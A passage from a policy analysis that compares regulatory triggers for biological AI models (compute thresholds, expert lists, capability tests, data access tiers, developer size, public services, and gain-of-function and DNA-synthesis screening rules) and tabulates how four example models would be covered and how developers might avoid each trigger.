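The attraction is that most biologists would never have to deal with it. They could publish low-risk models freely, and the government's few specialists could concentrate on the rest. A short list seems realistic, since RAND recommended action on only 13 of the 57 advanced tools assessed in its index.

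Developers would find it harder to predict whether a list will cover their model than whether a compute threshold will. A university group can estimate its training compute in an afternoon, but it may not know whether experts will consider its next model dangerous. Pannu concedes that experts don't yet share a full understanding of which capabilities matter or how to test for them. CAISI would also have to find the models, because their developers have no duty to report them.

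The proposal has not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026) still found no federal legislation giving an agency broad authority over AI.

### Measured capability

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes his question and calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

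A rule triggered by measured capability targets actual risks. It applies to any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size, training data or name. This is the only option that treats the assistant and the protein tool alike on the grounds that both could contribute to the same harm.

The main recommendation in the Belfer Center's report would impose duties on frontier developers whose models cross capability and compute thresholds. If a model must cross both, the DNA model would not be covered, however well it scores. If crossing either is enough, the DNA model could be covered, but so could a very large model with no dangerous abilities. The report's separate recommendation on smaller biological models would close part of the gap left by requiring both.

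Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a trigger based on abilities can't easily govern how developers train it. There is also no obvious threshold for biological abilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* compares biology with hacking, where a model can find and exploit a flaw entirely by computer. Biological harm requires physical work, so a model's contribution is a matter of degree.

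SecureBio warns that governments will improvise if they haven't agreed on a threshold in advance. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. To prepare for a similar situation in biology, SecureBio wants standard tests, access for independent evaluators, and legal protection for developers who test early and fix what they find.

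Someone also has to do the testing. A separate paper from the Belfer Center suggests that government-licensed private auditors enforce safety outcomes defined by the government. This could work for the assistant, whose developer can pay for audits. A university that gives its protein tool away probably can't, so a public body would have to assess the tool.

### Sensitive training data

A government can also control the data that would make a model dangerous. Pannu and colleagues have proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The Belfer Center describes a similar five-tier scheme that university researchers published in *Science* in February 2026:

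| Tier | Typical condition for access |
|---|---|
| Lowest | None, because the data is open |
| Second | Registration and monitoring |
| Third | A verified identity and an institutional affiliation |
| Fourth | Approval of the planned research |
| Highest | Government review of outputs, and strict control of any resulting model |

Researchers could analyse the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment but not download it. Pannu expects the restrictions to cover only a narrow range of new data, such as comprehensive measurements of how genetic changes affect pandemic pathogens. Scientists already accept similar limits on health records and human genetic data.

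This option would also make other safeguards last longer. Maiwald and colleagues could undo data filtering in protein models with few resources only because they had the excluded data. If the most useful data were hard to get, leaving it out of training would be a much stronger safeguard.

The controls would come too late for data that is already public, including most large sequence databases, so they would do little about the DNA model if it had learned only from existing genomes. They could also slow down scientists who need to share data quickly in an outbreak. But unpublished laboratory measurements would be hard to replace, even with the kind of AI agent that Frontier Model Forum warns could help restore filtered abilities.

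### Large developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Developers made early reasoning models much more capable through additional training after the main run, and thresholds written before this method existed didn't capture them. If future models keep learning after release, it may be unclear where one model ends and the next begins, while the company that develops them is easier to identify.

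A rule that applies to companies could also cover models that their own safety frameworks leave out. Google, for example, might have to assess AlphaGenome as well as Gemini. SB 53's revenue tier and the FRONTIER Act's spending tests partly take this approach, but they apply only to companies that also train a frontier model.

The California report cautions against using ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a fairly small company can build an influential model, while a headcount or revenue test could cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI development is a better measure. But no test of size would cover the institute or the university group, whose models are two of the three that matter here.

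### Public services

China regulates generative AI largely through the services that companies offer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

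Many harms, such as fraud and false news, grow with the number of users, and a regulator can find a public website more easily than a model on someone's computer. Basing oversight on the number of users also leaves laboratories free to experiment. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a version of this approach, with stricter rules for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

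The number of users is a poor trigger for oversight of biological misuse, because a single capable user could be enough to cause harm. The assistant and the video generator are clearly public services, but the DNA model and the protein tool probably aren't if people only download them. An assessment designed around public opinion would also be unlikely to examine what those two models can do in biology.

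### Experiments and DNA orders

A biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so controls on laboratory work apply to designs from any model and to those that people produce without AI.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research on a biological agent meets this definition if it could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. If research might meet the definition, an independent body has to review it before it can get federal money.

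The policy covers laboratory work based on computation, but generally not the computation itself. It applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent in a way that meets the definition, even if software produced the design. Purely computational research isn't prohibited, even when it uses models to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern".

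A US university can use a federal grant to train the DNA model and publish the weights. The policy would apply if the university's laboratory then proposed to build one of the model's designs and the result could be dangerous in one of the seven ways. If some of the federally funded training took place in a country of concern, the prohibition would cover the software project too.

A definition based on outcomes suits AI better than a list of known pathogens, because a model can generate something that isn't on any list. Such a definition also requires researchers to predict what a design will do. Pannu points out that existing biosafety guidelines assume a scientist made each genetic change deliberately. With a generative model, the scientist may not know why the design contains a particular change.

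The main limit on the policy's reach is that it binds only institutions that receive federal money. These institutions can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years, while others are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears among infectious disease and biosafety experts that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their implementation guidance.

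#### Screening DNA orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a second policy, on companies that make DNA to order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check who their customers are, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA will have to block jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

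The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers. That may be one reason AI companies support mandatory screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter supporting it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

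This policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Screening may also miss new designs, because much of it compares orders with known pathogens and toxins. The Belfer Center wants screeners to instead predict what a sequence would do. That requires good biological models, so advances in AI could help screeners as well as the people they are trying to stop.

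### The four models compared

The table assumes a typical version of each rule:

| Trigger | Frontier assistant | Video generator | Large DNA model | Small protein tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, above 10^26 | Caught | Probably caught needlessly | Missed | Missed |
| Mostly biological data, above 10^23 | Missed | Rightly left out | Caught | Missed |
| Experts' list of biological models | Missed | Rightly left out | Caught if listed | Caught if listed |
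| Measured biological capability | Caught | Rightly left out | Caught if tested | Caught if tested |
| Sensitive training data | Depends on its data | Rightly left out | Depends on its data | Depends on its data |
| Large developer | Caught | Caught needlessly | Missed | Missed |
| Public service | Caught | Caught needlessly | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Experiments and DNA orders | Only later laboratory work caught | Rightly left out | Only later laboratory work caught | Only later laboratory work caught |

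Using measured capability as the trigger gives the best results, but only if someone tests a model that a university releases as a free download. A compute threshold for general-purpose models plus an experts' list for biological ones could catch the same three models with much less testing, though it would probably also catch the video generator. Pannu's proposal already moves toward this approach, since it would separately fund CAISI to track language models and agents.

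If the protein tool were harmless, as most are, "missed" would be the right result, and a biological threshold low enough to catch it would create unnecessary work for the university.

### How developers could avoid each trigger

Rules that target one technology encourage people to switch to another. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that can produce similar commercial traits and may be just as risky.

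AI developers could try changing a model's label, its data mix or its size:

| Trigger | New label | New data mix | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, above 10^26 | Might help if the developer's intentions count | Works if the model becomes too narrow | Works |
| Mostly biological data, above 10^23 | No effect | Works if other data makes up more than half | Works |
| Experts' list | Works only if the list uses product names | Works if the model loses the listed ability | No effect if the ability remains |
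| Measured capability | No effect | Works if the score falls | Works if the score falls |
| Sensitive training data | No effect | Works, as intended | No effect |
| Large developer | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Public service | Might help if "research" tools are exempt | No effect | No effect |
| Experiments and DNA orders | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Making a model slightly smaller is often the cheapest way out. A developer who planned to use 1.1 × 10^23 operations could get below 10^23 by cutting compute by a tenth. Because parameters and training tokens each grow with roughly the square root of compute, that means only about 5% fewer of each:

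√0.9 ≈ 0.95

A developer could stop training a model just below the threshold that triggers oversight, and the model would lose very little ability. A regulator can't fix this by moving the threshold, because developers can stop just below any number. It would help to let experts extend oversight to models below the threshold.

If a developer leaves out controlled data to avoid a data rule, the rule has served its purpose. But a developer could get around the rule by using synthetic data from a model trained on the controlled data. This is a good reason to control models trained on the controlled data as well, as the *Science* proposal would at its highest tier.

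A model can score lower on a capability test without being less capable. SecureBio found that some newer assistants score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions. Refusals are worth having, but a regulator who relied on the lower score might exempt a model because of a safeguard that users can get around. Testers should therefore also measure what the model can do without refusals.

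Companies can also avoid a rule by changing something other than the model. They could move a project into a separate firm, although SB 53 blocks the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. A developer could avoid a rule about public services by publishing the model's weights instead of running a website. That would be worse for safety, because nobody could monitor the users.

Any of these triggers can fail if developers alone decide whether it applies to them. The California report cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that such rules may have little effect.

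### The case against wider coverage

Many biological models come from small academic groups that have no lawyers or safety staff. A requirement that Google could easily afford could make a university abandon a useful tool. The best answer to this problem is that the government could do most of the work of complying. The Belfer Center suggests a federal platform that would host biological models, check users and watch for suspicious activity, so each laboratory wouldn't have to build its own. The platform would need public funding and researchers who agree to use it.

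Open science is a more principled objection, because other researchers can check and improve a model only if they can get it. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 to non-commercial researchers through a website, without the code or parameters. After many scientists objected, the company released the code and let eligible academics request the parameters. The episode shows that the pressure for openness is strong, but also that researchers can work with a form of access between a public download and a closed service.

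Opponents can also say that no one has shown these models causing serious harm. The Congressional Research Service points out that AI-generated designs may not work and may pose no risk. This is a strong argument against licensing every biological model, but a weaker one against assessing a few of the most capable models before release, because a developer can't recall downloaded weights if the evidence changes.

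Assessing every tool would also mean spending most of the effort on software that couldn't hurt anyone, however large the team. If a proper assessment took one specialist two weeks, the 1,131 biological tools that RAND's team found would take that person more than 43 years, while the 57 it selected would take just over two. The Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical research that a country needs for its own security.

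Together, these objections make a good case against a broad biological category with a low threshold. They apply much less strongly to Pannu's proposal, which would not affect most academic developers. Its supporters still have to show that experts can pick the right models and do so before publication.

### Amending the AI Act

The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold and the designation criteria in Annex XIII by itself. To change the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), it would have to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree.

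They could amend the Act in several ways:

| Amendment | Large DNA model | Small protein tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count generality within one science | Covered, in the lower tier | Probably not covered | No duty to test for dangerous abilities |
| Add a biological category above 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Developers can adjust size or data |
| Let the Commission designate any model with a listed capability | Covered if designated | Covered if designated | Depends on experts and tests |

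Designating models by capability would be closest to Pannu's proposal. The Act's scientific panel could advise on which abilities to list, and the Commission could apply the systemic-risk tier's duties to the few models that have them. The ban on nudification apps shows that EU legislators are willing to add a rule for a specific harm regardless of a model's size or generality.

Besides adding a new definition, legislators would have to narrow the exemption for scientific research. Otherwise, the university group could argue that its protein tool was exempt. They would also have to let the Commission examine a model before its weights became public. They might want to reduce the penalties too, since the current maximum fine of €15 million or more could far exceed an academic group's whole budget.

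EU legislators could instead leave the AI Act unchanged and control what laboratories can order, for example through the proposed EU Biotech Act. That would avoid the argument over what counts as a general-purpose model, but it wouldn't make anyone test a DNA model before publishing it.
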